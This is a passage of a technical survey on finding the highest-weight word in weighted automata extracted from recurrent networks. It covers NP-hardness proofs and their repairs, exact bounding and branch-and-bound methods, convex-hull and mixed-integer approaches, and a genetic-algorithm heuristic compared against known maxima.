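For words of length 1 to k, the threshold question is in NP, because multiplying at most k matrices is enough to check a proposed word. If the weights are fractions, the exact intermediate results grow by a limited number of digits per symbol, so the check stays fast.

For NP, checking time is measured against the length of the input, which includes the length bound k. In decimal notation, a million takes only seven digits, but the word to be checked could have a million symbols. Gutiérrez and colleagues therefore write k in unary, as a string of k ones, so that checking time is in effect measured against k itself. Goodman (1998), in *Parsing Inside-Out*, does the same for hidden Markov models, which move randomly between hidden states and emit symbols on the way. The two-coin automaton is a very simple example. Goodman adds that without a given length the problem is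 still NP-hard, but the argument for membership in NP fails because the most likely word might be exponentially long.

Showing membership in NP is the easy half of proving NP-completeness. The other half is showing that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, which one does by translating a known NP-complete problem into it. Gutiérrez and colleagues start from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a directed graph (a set of vertices with arrows between them) has a round trip along the arrows that visits every vertex exactly once.

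The automaton has one state per vertex of the graph and one symbol per arrow. The symbol for the arrow from u to v has a single transition, from state u to state v. Each vertex has its own prime number, and the weight of a transition is the prime of the vertex it enters. A word is a list of arrows. Its weight is the product of the primes of the vertices entered along the route if the arrows join up, and 0 if they don't.

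Let α be the product of all the primes in use. A number has only one prime factorisation, so a word of weight α enters every vertex exactly once. With three vertices and the primes 2, 3 and 5, α is 30, and the round trip 1→2→3→1 weighs 3 · 5 · 2 = 30.

This does not yet guarantee that the route is a cycle, and the printed proof has a gap here. Every state has start weight 1 and final weight 1, so a route may begin and end anywhere. For example, the graph with arrows 1→2, 2→1 and 1→3 has no Hamiltonian cycle because no arrow leaves vertex 3, yet the route 1→2→1→3 enters each vertex once and weighs 3 · 2 · 5 = 30. According to the proof, a route that has as many arrows as vertices and visits each vertex once must end where it began. But the route is already at its first vertex before it enters any, so it can enter that vertex later and end somewhere else. As printed, the automaton detects a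 path that visits every vertex once and whose first vertex has an incoming arrow, which is a weaker condition than having a Hamiltonian cycle.

The repair is to make one vertex the only start state and the only final state. Every Hamiltonian cycle passes through that vertex and can begin there, so the repair excludes none of them. Conversely, a route that enters every vertex exactly once and ends where it began is a Hamiltonian cycle. In the example, with vertex 1 as that state, the false solution ends at vertex 3, which is not a final state, so its weight is now 0.

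The repaired automaton is deterministic, so its heaviest word is easy to find. The hard question is whether any word weighs exactly α, since heavier words may exist that enter the vertices with large primes again and again. Gutiérrez and colleagues convert this question into one about a threshold by adapting the trick of Gimbert and Oualhadj. If t is the weight of a word in the automaton A, they build a second automaton B in which the same word weighs

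(t + 1 − α)(1 + α − t) = 1 − (t − α)².

All the weights are whole numbers, so the word has weight 1 in B if t = α, and 0 or less otherwise. B has a word of weight at least 1 exactly when the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

Multiplying out the product gives each word up to four paths in B. On the round trip through three vertices, these weigh 930, 870, −899 and −900, which add up to 1, so the weight of a single path isn't enough to identify the round trip. The construction also works with only two symbols if each arrow is encoded as a string of a's and b's and k is increased to match. The repair doesn't affect this encoding, so bounded weight maximisation, in its threshold form, is NP-complete even with whole-number weights and a two-symbol alphabet, as the theorem states.

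### One small automaton per clause

Another proof needs no negative weights and shows more clearly why the problem is hard. It starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a given set. Each clause joins three variables or negated variables by "or". Goodman used 3-SAT for hidden Markov models. Wu and He (2020), in *Optimal switching sequence for switched linear systems*, used it for a closely related problem in control theory, which is to choose a sequence of K matrices from a given set, with repetitions allowed, so that applying them to a start vector maximises some function of the result. If the function is linear, this is the problem of finding the heaviest word of length K in a weighted automaton. One application of the control problem is choosing the order of antibiotics in a treatment against resistant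 bacteria.

An assignment for n variables is a word of n letters, each T or F. For each clause, a deterministic automaton with 2n + 1 states tracks how many letters it has read and whether any of them has satisfied the clause. It gives an assignment weight 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 if it isn't. Placing the automata for all the clauses side by side adds their weights, so the weight of a word is the number of clauses it satisfies.

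Two variables and clauses of length two are enough to see it work:

| Word (x, then y) | x or y | not x or y | x or not y | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| TF | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| FT | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| FF | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The heaviest word is TT, with weight 3, and it satisfies all three clauses. Add a fourth clause, "not x or not y", and TT loses its lead. Every assignment now satisfies three clauses out of four, and a maximum of 3 instead of 4 shows that no assignment satisfies them all. In general, m clauses are satisfiable together exactly when the maximum is m. (Wu and He's printed proof has a minus sign in the objective. It fits a minimisation problem, and one has to drop it to maximise.)

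Each small automaton is trivial to maximise alone, since any word that satisfies its clause reaches the maximum. The heaviest single path in the whole automaton weighs 1 whatever the clauses are, so finding it doesn't help solve the problem. The hardness comes entirely from adding up the path weights, because a single word has to maximise the total across all the small automata.

The construction uses only two symbols, and every transition has weight 0 or 1. Dividing the start weights by m gives a probabilistic automaton in which the weight of a word is the fraction of clauses it satisfies. So bounded weight maximisation would remain NP-hard even if an extraction method produced only nonnegative weights.

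Goodman's version has a separate part for each literal of each clause, so a clause with two true literals would otherwise contribute two paths and could make up for a clause with none. Each word therefore begins with one digit per clause, 1, 2 or 3, that names a literal which satisfies it, so at most one path per clause fits the word. With f clauses and v variables, the most likely word has probability 3^(−f) · 2^(−(v−1)) if the formula is satisfiable, and less if it is not. Goodman points out that finding the most likely sequence of hidden states is easy. Finding the most likely word is hard only because several state sequences can produce the same word.

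### Settling for a nearly heaviest word

In the clause construction, the difference between yes and no is small, 4 against 3 in the example, so the construction does not rule out a fast algorithm that gets close to the maximum. *Complexity of Comparing Hidden Markov Models* (Lyngsø and Pedersen, 2001) proves that, for hidden Markov models, approximating the probability of the most likely word within any constant factor is NP-hard. Even a fast method guaranteed only to find a word with at least one per cent of the highest probability could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently.

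Chaining copies of the probabilistic clause automaton can turn a small gap into a large one. The chained automaton reads one assignment after another and picks a clause at random for each. If the assignment satisfies the clause, the automaton continues to the next assignment, and otherwise it rejects. The weight of the whole word is therefore the product of the fractions of clauses that the successive assignments satisfy.

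If the formula is satisfiable, repeating a satisfying assignment gives weight 1. The four clauses above cannot all be satisfied at once, so every assignment contributes a factor of 3/4, and after sixteen assignments the weight is (3/4)¹⁶, about 0.01. The chained automaton has about sixteen times as many states as the original. With m clauses, the number of copies needed for a given gap between the two cases grows in proportion to m, so the translation stays efficient.

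This also rules out additive guarantees, such as "within 0.05 of the maximum", which are the useful kind in a worst-case search because thresholds and tolerances are absolute numbers. An algorithm that always came within even 0.4 of the maximum could distinguish a maximum of 1 from a maximum of 0.01, and so could solve 3-SAT. With signed weights, even deciding whether any word has positive weight is NP-hard, because the automaton B from the Hamiltonian cycle proof has such a word only if the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

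Comparing two automata is also hard. Lyngsø and Pedersen showed that computing either of two common distances between hidden Markov models is NP-hard. The L∞ distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any one word. When an extracted automaton and its specification are both hidden Markov models, checking one against the other means finding this distance. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all words.

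Their technique does not extend to norms with an even exponent, such as the L2 distance, which is built from squared differences. There is a good reason for that. A product automaton can give each word the squared difference as its weight, and the sum of these weights over all words follows from a system of linear equations. An overall squared error can thus be easy to compute exactly for two automata whose largest error is hard to find. (When one of the two is a network, there is no such system of equations to solve.)

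### The network is no easier

*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) studied the same questions for the networks themselves, which bears on whether extraction makes the search harder. The networks have rational weights and a single layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. At each step, the network gives a probability to every possible next symbol and to stopping, and the weight of a word is the product of the probabilities along the way.

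Whether any word has a weight above a given value is undecidable for these networks, even with a one-symbol alphabet. The proof constructs a network that simulates an arbitrary computer program in its hidden vector as the network reads the word. If the program runs forever, every word weighs less than 0.12, and if it halts, some word weighs at least 0.25.

The question becomes decidable for a consistent network, one whose probabilities over all finite words add up to 1. To find out whether any word weighs more than 0.4, for example, we can go through the words one by one and add up their weights. Either such a word turns up, or the total eventually passes 0.6, and then the remaining words together weigh less than 0.4, so no such word exists. The same argument works for any automaton with nonnegative weights that add up to 1 over all words. But it sets no limit on how long the search takes,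 and Chen and colleagues proved that no computable function of a consistent network's size bounds the length of its highest-weight word. Consistency is also undecidable, so a user cannot always find out whether the method applies.

Finding the highest-weight word of a consistent network is NP-complete when the word's length is at most some polynomial in the size of the network. It is also APX-hard, so no efficient method can get within an arbitrarily small percentage of the optimum unless P equals NP. Chen and colleagues call these results surprising because the problem is hard for automata only when a word can have many paths, whereas a network processes each word in only one way. In a network, the nonlinear units make the problem hard. Chen and colleagues expect the same results for more complicated networks such as LSTMs.

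Okudono and colleagues extract weighted automata from networks that output a plain number instead of a product of probabilities. The clause construction also works for ReLU networks with this kind of output, because such a network can store the states of all the clause automata in units that are always 0 or 1 and output the number of satisfied clauses.

So extraction doesn't make the search easy, with or without a length limit. The automaton's advantage has to come from its speed and the linear structure of its matrices.

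### Small instances

NP-completeness implies nothing about the difficulty of searching one particular automaton with k = 14. Gutiérrez and colleagues found the exact maxima of nine automata by trying every word, up to length 14 for four symbols and length 9 for ten symbols. With four symbols, there are about 358 million words, which a computer can easily check. But exhaustive search soon becomes impractical, since going from length 14 to length 20 multiplies the number of words by about 4,000.

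The automata in the hardness proofs also look rather different from extracted ones. A 3-SAT formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses gives an automaton with 20,200 states, while extraction from Okudono and colleagues' test networks gave average sizes of up to about 38 states. Seven states are enough for undecidability when words can be arbitrarily long, so the small size of extracted automata doesn't show that they are easy to search. But neither proof shows that the search must be hard for an automaton with a few dozen states and a length limit of 20.

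Some automata have a structure that makes the highest-weight word easy to find, even at great lengths. Wu and He list several such cases, including automata with a fixed number of matrices that commute, meaning their order of multiplication doesn't matter. The two-coin automaton is an example because its matrices are diagonal. The weight of a word depends only on how many a's and b's it contains, so for length 20 there are 21 cases to compare instead of about a million words.

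The parentheses task has a similar shortcut. Digits don't affect the specified score, so a search can skip them and check only the roughly two million strings of parentheses up to length 20. In the extracted six-state automaton, however, digits change the weight slightly, so the shortcut no longer gives the exact maximum. To use it safely, we would have to bound how much the digits can add.

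## Exact search and guaranteed upper bounds on an automaton

An exact search can skip words, but it must show that none of them is heavier than the best word found. To do this, it needs an upper bound on how much the unread part of a word can contribute to its weight. Strong bounds are available when the weights are probabilities, but the signed weights of extracted automata rule out several methods.

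### Deterministic automata

Gutiérrez and colleagues point out that, for a deterministic automaton, the search amounts to finding the longest path in a weighted graph. Dynamic programming finds this path by building the results for longer words from those for shorter ones. For each state, the algorithm keeps the largest and smallest products of weights over all words of length i that lead there. To get to length i + 1, it multiplies both numbers by the weight of every outgoing transition and keeps the largest and smallest results that arrive at each state. At every length, it also multiplies both numbers by each state's final weight and records the highest value.

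The smallest product matters because multiplying it by a negative weight can make it the largest. Suppose an automaton has a single state with start and final weight 1, and the symbols a and b have weights −2 and 1.5. After one symbol, the largest product is 1.5 and the smallest is −2. The heaviest word of length 2 is aa, with weight 4. A search that kept only the largest product would return bb, with weight 2.25.

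The method works for any real weights and takes two multiplications for each transition at each length. With 25 states, ten symbols and k = 20, that is at most 10,000 multiplications. However, extracted automata are generally neither deterministic nor equivalent to a deterministic automaton.

### Weights that form a distribution

When a word has many paths, two numbers per state are not enough. For automata that generate words at random, *Finding the Most Probable String and the Consensus String* (de la Higuera and Oncina, 2011) discards prefixes based on their total probability. In these automata, the start weights add up to 1. At each state, the final weight and the weights of all outgoing transitions also add up to 1. The weights of all words therefore add up to 1.

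The user chooses a threshold p and a length bound b. The search keeps a queue of prefixes with their state vectors, starting with the empty word, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a prefix from the queue and extend it by each symbol in turn, multiplying its vector by the symbol's matrix.
2. If the extended word has probability p or more, return it.
3. Otherwise add up the entries of the new vector. The sum is the total probability of all words that begin with the new prefix. If it is at least p and the prefix is shorter than b, put the prefix in the queue.

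If the queue empties, no word of length at most b has probability p. This conclusion is sound because a word cannot be more probable than a set of words that contains it.

The same totals give an estimate of the search's running time. Different prefixes of the same length share no continuations, so at most 1/p prefixes of each length can have a total of p or more. Each of these prefixes needs one vector-matrix product per symbol. With |Σ| symbols and |Q| states, the whole search takes about b·|Σ|·|Q|²/p multiplications.

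To find the maximum, one can sample words from the automaton and use the highest probability among them as p. If word lengths have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the search can ignore all words longer than μ + σ/√p, because their combined probability is below p. On four-state automata with twelve symbols, the search took 0.10 seconds, while a method that used only sampling took 157 seconds.

*Computing the Most Probable String with a Probabilistic Finite State Machine* (de la Higuera and Oncina, 2013) describes a later version that needs neither p nor b. It always extends the prefix with the highest upper bound and stops when no bound exceeds the best probability found. On 464 random automata, it queued at most about 2/p prefixes, where p is now the probability of the most probable word. This result excludes 16 more automata whose most probable word was so improbable that the queue grew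 too large. On 63% of the automata, the word with the most probable single path was not the most probable word, and in the worst case it ranked 277th.

The coin automaton suits this kind of pruning because its weights add up to 1 over all words of any one length. The two heaviest words of length 20 are the one made only of a's and the one made only of b's, each with weight 0.061. At most 16 prefixes of each length can have a total that high, although there are about a million words of length 20.

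The pruning fails for two reasons when the weights don't form a probability distribution. First, if the weights have no fixed total, nothing limits the number of heavy prefixes. In the extracted automata of Gutiérrez and colleagues, random words weigh between 0.38 and 0.78 on average, and the heaviest word they found in any of them weighs 1.17. Dividing all weights by their total wouldn't help, because with four symbols there are about 10¹² words of length 20. The heaviest one would have a probability of roughly 10⁻¹², and 1/p would be about as large as the number of words. Second, if some weights are negative, the search could discard a prefix that leads to the heaviest word, since two continuations with weights 5 and −5 have a total of 0.

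### Best-first search with non-negative weights

Non-negative weights that don't form a distribution still allow an exact search. *A\*, shortest string decoding for non-idempotent semirings* (Gorman and Allauzen, 2022) presents one for speech recognition, where an automaton called a lattice holds the candidate transcriptions of a recording. A* search finds the best path through a graph by always extending the partial path whose weight so far, combined with an estimate for the remainder, is best. If the estimate is never too pessimistic, the first complete path the search selects is the best one.

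Their algorithm first works backwards through the automaton to compute the total weight of all paths from each state to the end. It then builds an equivalent deterministic automaton, but only for the prefixes that the search reaches. Prefixes whose state vectors are multiples of each other share a state. The priority of a prefix is the total weight of all its completions. Because these weights are non-negative, the total is an upper bound on the weight of any single completion.

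The proof requires a monotone ordering of the weights, meaning that adding the same weight to two others, or multiplying both by it, never reverses their order. Non-negative numbers satisfy this, but signed numbers don't, because multiplying by −1 reverses their order. The algorithm also requires an automaton without cycles. If words are limited to length k, the cycles can be removed by copying every state for each position from 0 to k, so a 25-state automaton with k = 20 grows to 525 states.

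Gorman and Allauzen tested the search on 700 lattices from Google Voice Search. For some of them, the complete deterministic automaton had around 100,000 states, but the search built only hundreds. In the worst case, the search still builds exponentially many states. Lattices are probably a favourable case, since the recogniser has already removed unlikely paths. When billions of completions have similar weights, their total weight is a poor guide to the weight of the heaviest one.

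### Letting each state choose its own symbol

Replacing the total with a maximum gives a tighter estimate. In the coin example, imagine a player who must name a two-symbol word before the tosses and wins if the tosses spell it. The best choice, aa or bb, wins with probability 0.41. If the player sees which coin was picked, they can name aa for the first coin and bb for the second, and win with probability 0.81. The second game is easier to analyse, and its best winning probability is an upper bound on that of the first.

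For any automaton with non-negative weights, let U₀ be the final vector β and compute

Uⱼ(q) = maxₓ Σᵣ M(x)(q,r) · Uⱼ₋₁(r)

for each state q. Every state picks the symbol that suits it best, whereas in a real word all states must read the same symbol. It follows that every word w of length j satisfies

A(w) ≤ α · Uⱼ.

The proof is by induction on the length. Suppose Uⱼ₋₁ is at least as large, entry by entry, as M(x₂)⋯M(xⱼ)β. Multiplying both vectors by the non-negative matrix M(x₁) preserves the inequality, and replacing x₁ with the best symbol for each state can only raise the larger side. One pass gives the bounds for all lengths up to k and takes about k·|Σ|·n² multiplications, or 125,000 for 25 states, ten symbols and k = 20.

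The same two problems arise in planning antibiotic treatments, where each drug is modeled as a matrix of mutation probabilities. Tran and Yang (2015) proved in *Antibiotics Time Machine is NP-hard* that choosing the whole sequence of drugs in advance is NP-hard. They also note that one variant is a Markov decision process, which dynamic programming can solve. Tuncer and Kocuk (2025) call the two versions static and dynamic in *Risk-Averse Antibiotics Time Machine Problem*. In the dynamic version, the doctor checks the bacteria's genotype after each dose and uses the result to choose the next drug.

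In the coin automaton, U₀ is (1, 1). The best symbol is a for the first state and b for the second, so U₁ is (0.9, 0.9) and U₂ is (0.81, 0.81). The bound for length 2 is therefore 0.81, against a true maximum of 0.41. Fixing part of the word tightens the bound. After a first symbol a, the state vector is (0.45, 0.05), and the bound on any completion is (0.45 + 0.05) · 0.9 = 0.45. A first symbol b gives the same bound. With both symbols fixed, there is nothing left to maximize over, so the bound is exact.

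### Upper and lower vectors for signed weights

With signed weights, the induction fails when a matrix entry is negative, because a large value in the next state then lowers the result. The remedy is to carry a lower vector L along with U. Write m⁺ for max(m, 0) and m⁻ for max(−m, 0), and let both vectors start as β. Then

Uⱼ(q) = maxₓ Σᵣ [M(x)(q,r)⁺ · Uⱼ₋₁(r) − M(x)(q,r)⁻ · Lⱼ₋₁(r)],

Lⱼ(q) = minₓ Σᵣ [M(x)(q,r)⁺ · Lⱼ₋₁(r) − M(x)(q,r)⁻ · Uⱼ₋₁(r)].

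Computing U means multiplying positive entries by the upper value and negative entries by the lower one, and computing L means doing the reverse. A word of length j weighs at most Σ [α(q)⁺Uⱼ(q) − α(q)⁻Lⱼ(q)], summed over all states. This takes roughly twice as much computation as the non-negative version.

For the signed version of the coin automaton, U₁ is (0.5, 0.4) and L₁ is (0.5, −0.4), so the bound for length 2 is 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.41, which is exact. The bounds for lengths 3 and 4 are also exact. The original coin automaton gives each word the same weight as the signed version does, but its bound is 0.81, so how tight the bound is depends on how the automaton is written. Any invertible change of coordinates preserves word weights but may change the bound. Since all these bounds are sound, one can compute several and keep the lowest.

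Often, however, mixed signs loosen the bound, because the method allows different states to read different words and so misses cancellation between them. Subtracting an exact copy of the signed coin automaton from the original gives every word weight 0, but the bound for length 2 is 0.32, because the original can read aa (0.41) while the copy reads ab (0.09). Fixing the first symbol doesn't improve this bound.

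Checking a network against a specification has this form. In the parentheses task, the extracted automaton can read a word that scores 3/4 while the specification reads a different word that scores 0. The initial bound on their difference is therefore close to 0.75 at best, but the largest difference that Gutiérrez and colleagues found was about 0.0141.

The gap between U and L can also grow with length. If the absolute values in every row of some symbol's matrix add up to 1.5, each step with that symbol multiplies the gap by at least 1.5, and twenty such steps multiply it by more than 3,000.

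The two vectors make it possible to treat the ten digits in the parentheses task as one symbol. A single matrix replaces the ten digit matrices. Each of its entries is a range from the smallest to the largest of the ten corresponding values, and the calculation always uses the end of the range that gives the safer result. This leaves three symbols and about 5 × 10⁹ words up to length 20, instead of 4 × 10²¹. The bound is looser, but it covers every choice of digits.

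### Branch and bound

To close the gap between the bound and the best known word, a search can fix symbols one at a time, as in the coin example. This is called branch and bound. Compute Uⱼ and Lⱼ once for all lengths up to k, and take any word, perhaps from a heuristic, as the best so far. Keep a list of open prefixes, at first only the empty one, and repeat:

1. Take the open prefix with the highest bound and extend it by each symbol.
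2. Weigh each extended word, and record it if it beats the best so far.
3. Bound each extension's possible continuations by using its state vector in place of α, for every length that remains.
4. Keep an extension open only if its bound exceeds the best weight found.

At any point in the search, every word up to length k has already been weighed, begins with an open prefix, or begins with a discarded prefix whose bound was no higher than the best weight found. The true maximum therefore lies between the best weight found and the highest bound among the open prefixes. Whenever the search stops, the width of this **certified interval** is a proven limit on the search error s. If no prefix is open, the best word found is a certified maximum.

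Suppose we search the original coin automaton for words of length 2 and have already computed the weight of aa. The interval starts as 0.41 to 0.81. Fixing the first symbol narrows it to 0.41 to 0.45, and fixing the second makes the two bounds equal. If we only need to know whether some word of this length reaches 0.5, we can stop after fixing the first symbol, because the upper bound of 0.45 proves that none does.

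The number of open prefixes can still grow exponentially, so a search that runs out of time may return an interval too wide to use. Lowering the upper end usually takes most of the computation. Kocuk (2020), in *Optimization Problems Involving Matrix Multiplication with Applications in Material Science and Biology*, observed this in the design of reflective coatings, a related problem that also involves a product of matrices. The solver found good designs early, and most of its work was proving them optimal.

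### Keeping only the corners

Wu and He avoid loose bounds altogether by comparing the state vectors of different prefixes. Think of the vectors of all prefixes of one length as points in n-dimensional space. Their convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains them all, and its corners are the extreme points. The algorithm keeps only these:

1. Start with the start vector as the only point.
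2. Multiply every point by every symbol's matrix.
3. For each new point, solve a linear program that looks for a plane separating it from all the others. If there is none, the point is not a corner, so delete it.
4. Repeat up to length k, then evaluate the remaining points and trace the best one back to its word.

For words of length at most k, the algorithm evaluates the corners at every length up to k. It is exact because any point that is not a corner is a weighted average of corners. Multiplying by matrices and by the final vector preserves such averages, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. So for any continuation of a deleted prefix, some corner gives at least as large a value with the same continuation. This holds whether the automaton's weights are positive or negative.

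For the coin automaton at length 20, the algorithm keeps 21 points, one for each possible number of a's. When the weights are non-negative, one could also delete every point that lies below an average of other points in all coordinates. At length 2, this would remove ab and ba and leave only aa and bb.

If Nᵢ is the largest number of corners at length i, the running time grows with the sum of i·Nᵢ² over all lengths, multiplied by |Σ|²·n^4.5 and a logarithmic factor. The algorithm therefore runs in polynomial time when Nᵢ is polynomial in i. Wu and He prove that Nᵢ is polynomial for a fixed number of commuting matrices, for sets in which at most one matrix has rank above one, for pairs of two-by-two matrices that share an eigenvector, and for all pairs of two-by-two matrices of zeros and ones. They leave open whether this holds for every finite set of two-by-two matrices. Changing the automaton's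 coordinates doesn't affect the number of corners, so it doesn't reduce the running time.

The algorithm was tested on random matrices with entries between −1 and 1, with the squared length of the final vector as the objective to maximise. It was compared with Baron, a general-purpose global optimisation solver, which had a ten-minute limit. Each row of the table covers ten instances.

| States | Matrices | Length | Wu and He's average time (seconds) | Optimum found by Baron | Optimum proved by Baron |
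|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 0.013 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 0.031 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 500 | 0.289 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 100 | 1.09 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 2.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 50 | 59.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 58.4 | 0 | 0 |

Their algorithm solved every instance in the table, but with eight or more states and length 100 it exceeded the ten-minute limit. The result in the last row is less impressive because exhaustive search is also fast there. With two matrices and length 20, there are only about two million prefixes, and trying them all takes some 2 × 10⁸ multiplications, or about a second on a laptop. In ten dimensions, so many points may be corners that testing them takes more time than it saves. With eight states and length 50, there are about 10¹⁵ words, so the algorithm does save time over trying them all.

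### Using a mixed-integer solver

Kocuk turns the search into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each position in the word has one variable per symbol, which is 1 if the symbol appears there and 0 otherwise. Each symbol also has its own copy of the state vector, and the constraints force every copy to zero except the chosen symbol's. The next state vector is the sum of these copies, each multiplied by its symbol's matrix. Gurobi, a commercial solver, solves the program by branch and bound.

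The constraints require a region with flat sides that contains every reachable state vector. For probabilities, this can be the set of vectors whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1. For signed weights, it can be defined by upper and lower limits on each entry, which can be computed by running the two-vector method forwards from α.

On real data for 15 antibiotics and 16 genotypes, the solver found the best treatment of length 15 in an average of 147 or 166 seconds, depending on how Kocuk estimated the probabilities. Trying all treatments would have taken an estimated 10¹³ seconds. With 32 states, 30 drugs and treatments of length 10, the solver took about seven minutes. In each case it stopped once the upper and lower bounds were within 0.001 of each other.

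These sizes are close to those of extracted automata, but the matrices are much simpler. They have no negative entries, and each genotype can change into at most four others, or five in the 32-state problem. Near length 15, each additional dose doubled or tripled the running time, so length 20 might take between one and a half and ten hours even with these simpler matrices. Wu and He also tried a linearised formulation on their signed matrices, but both Baron and Gurobi had numerical problems on small instances because of the large constants in the constraints. These problems might be less severe for extracted automata, because their outputs stay near the range from 0 to 1.

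Tuncer and Kocuk extended the approach to uncertain matrices and reported the remaining gap when the bounds had not met. They also added the identity matrix as a "drug" that does nothing, which allows treatments shorter than the limit. The same technique would extend a search over words of length exactly k to words of length at most k.

One of their shortcuts would be unsafe in a worst-case search. For treatments of length 7 and 8, they kept only the drugs that appeared in the best shorter treatments from the same starting genotype, which left between one and six of the 23 drugs. An upper bound computed this way covers only treatments that use those drugs, and the best longer treatment might use a drug that was excluded.

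### Rounding

A bound is sound only if the arithmetic used to compute it is sound. Gutiérrez and colleagues used exact fractions of unlimited size, which is safe but slow because the numbers grow. If each weight has 53 binary digits, as in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the product along a single path for a word of length 20 has 22 factors and can need over a thousand binary digits.

Floating-point arithmetic is much faster than exact arithmetic, and over twenty steps its rounding errors are usually tiny compared with an extraction error of 0.05. But they could still make a search discard the best prefix when a comparison is close. Rounding every upper value up and every lower value down fixes this for the U and L vectors. The weight of the returned word needs only one exact calculation, at the end. Rounding is harder to handle in the corner test, because it can make a true corner look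 like an average of its neighbours. A solver's certificate also holds only up to the solver's tolerances, unless it is checked in exact arithmetic.

### Which methods suit extracted automata

The twelve automata that Gutiérrez and colleagues extracted have 6 to 25 states, four, six or ten symbols, and signed weights, and words are limited to 20 symbols. They knew of no earlier algorithm for maximising over general rational weights. Wu and He's algorithm covers such weights, although they describe it as a method for control problems. Nobody appears to have published tests of this algorithm, Kocuk's program or the two-vector bound using automata extracted from recurrent networks. The only exact results for these automata come from exhaustive search over shorter words, which was used to evaluate a heuristic.

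For four symbols, an exact search up to length 20 nevertheless looks feasible. Each word of length 20 consists of a ten-symbol prefix and a ten-symbol suffix, with about a million possibilities for each. The search computes the state vector after every prefix and, working backwards from β, the corresponding vector for every suffix. The weight of a word is the dot product of its prefix and suffix vectors. With 12 states, all 1.1 × 10¹² combinations take about 1.3 × 10¹³ multiplications, which is about 20 minutes at ten billion per second. Exact arithmetic is necessary only for the few words whose weights are so close to the maximum that rounding errors could change which is largest.

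Ten symbols would multiply this work by about 90 million. But the four ten-symbol automata have only six states each. Wu and He's algorithm handled ten slightly smaller matrices at length 100 in under three seconds, so it is the natural method to try on these automata.

The automata with six symbols are harder because they have 9 to 25 states, probably too many for the corner method, and about 3,300 times as many words as with four symbols. Branch and bound or Kocuk's program would at least return a certified interval, but no one can predict how wide it would be. Comparing an automaton with a specification is harder still. In the parentheses task, the combined automaton has 14 states and twelve symbols, and the two-vector bound starts at around fifty times the largest departure found.

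## Genetic-algorithm search and how close it comes to the maximum

Apart from random guessing, a genetic algorithm is the only search that Gutiérrez and colleagues ran on their extracted automata at the full length of 20 symbols. It keeps a collection of words, combines parts of the words with higher weights into new ones, and repeats this until time runs out. It returns a word and its weight but no upper bound, so one can measure the search error only on automata whose maximum is already known.

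### From one population to the next

Genetic algorithms borrow their vocabulary from biology. The candidates are individuals, the current collection of them is the population, and the quantity to maximise is the fitness. Here the individuals are words of length 1 to k, and the fitness of a word is its weight. Starting from a population of words, the algorithm of Gutiérrez and colleagues repeats five steps:

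1. Compute the weight of every word and sort the population by weight.
2. Choose parents by rank, so that words higher in the list are more likely to be chosen.
3. Cut each parent in two places and swap the middle pieces (two-point crossover). If a child is longer than k, cut off the end.
4. Make random changes to some of the children (mutation).
5. Put the children into the population in place of older words (replacement).

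Suppose k is 8 and the parents are aabbba and babababb. Cut the first into aa, bbb and a, and the second into b, ababab and b. Swapping the middle pieces gives bbbbb and aaabababa, which has nine symbols and so loses its last one. In the two-coin automaton, bbbbb weighs about 0.295, while both parents weigh less than 0.001. Part of the gain comes from the shorter length, but most comes from bringing the b's together.

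Choosing parents by rank suits extracted automata because it depends only on the order of the words' weights. A common alternative, choosing parents with probability proportional to their fitness, does not work for negative weights and has little effect when the weights are close together. For example, a word of weight 0.80 would be only slightly more likely to become a parent than one of weight 0.75, even if the first were the best in the population and the second were average.

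The main experiments used a population of 200 words, a length limit of 20 and a running time of 120 seconds. The search examines about 1,500 words per second, so a run covers about 180,000 words, or 900 times the population size.

### Storing matrix products

The search spends nearly all its time computing the weights of words. Crossover copies whole stretches of a word, so the same short blocks of symbols recur often in the population. The program therefore stores the matrix product for each block and reuses it when the block recurs. With this table, it examined 3.8 times as many words per second.

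Gutiérrez and colleagues published the program with the test automata and a script for each experiment. Their example command allows blocks of up to six symbols, so a word of length 20 splits into four blocks. Computing its weight can then take four vector-matrix multiplications instead of twenty, if the table already holds all four blocks. There are 4,096 six-symbol blocks over an alphabet of four symbols and a million over an alphabet of ten, so with a large alphabet the table's usefulness depends much more on blocks recurring within the population.

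The program uses exact fractions, which slow it down and are unnecessary for a heuristic, since a rounding error during the search can at worst make the algorithm prefer a slightly lighter parent. For a 25-state automaton, a word of length 20 takes about 12,500 multiplications without any stored products. At 200 million floating-point multiplications per second, a modest speed for a laptop, the program would process 16,000 words per second, about ten times the reported rate.

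### Against random search

The first test compared the genetic algorithm with random search, which draws words at random and keeps the heaviest. The genetic algorithm did better on all twelve extracted automata, although it examined about a tenth as many words per second. Selection and crossover therefore find useful structure in these automata.

Random search is a weak baseline, though. At roughly 15,000 words per second, it examines 1.8 million words in two minutes. If it draws all words with equal probability, we can be 95% confident that fewer than two words in a million are heavier than the best one it finds. With ten symbols and a length limit of 20, two in a million is still about 2 × 10¹⁴ words. A search that beats this result has found a rare word, but many heavier ones may remain.

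The genetic algorithm's own run doesn't support even this kind of estimate, because its words descend from one another and so are not a random sample. The share of heavy words among them is not evidence of the share among all words.

### Against the true maximum

The more informative test used the nine automata for which exhaustive search had found the exact maximum over shorter words. In repeated runs, the genetic algorithm found this maximum at least once on five of them and never on the other four.

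The genetic algorithm's worst result was on L(10,6), an automaton with ten symbols and six states. Its runs averaged 0.5982, which is 0.046 (about 7%) below the maximum of 0.6442. That gap is nearly as large as the error of 0.05 that the extraction procedure tolerates on a single word, and more than three times the largest departure in the parentheses task. With an error of this size, the search could easily miss a violation of a specification.

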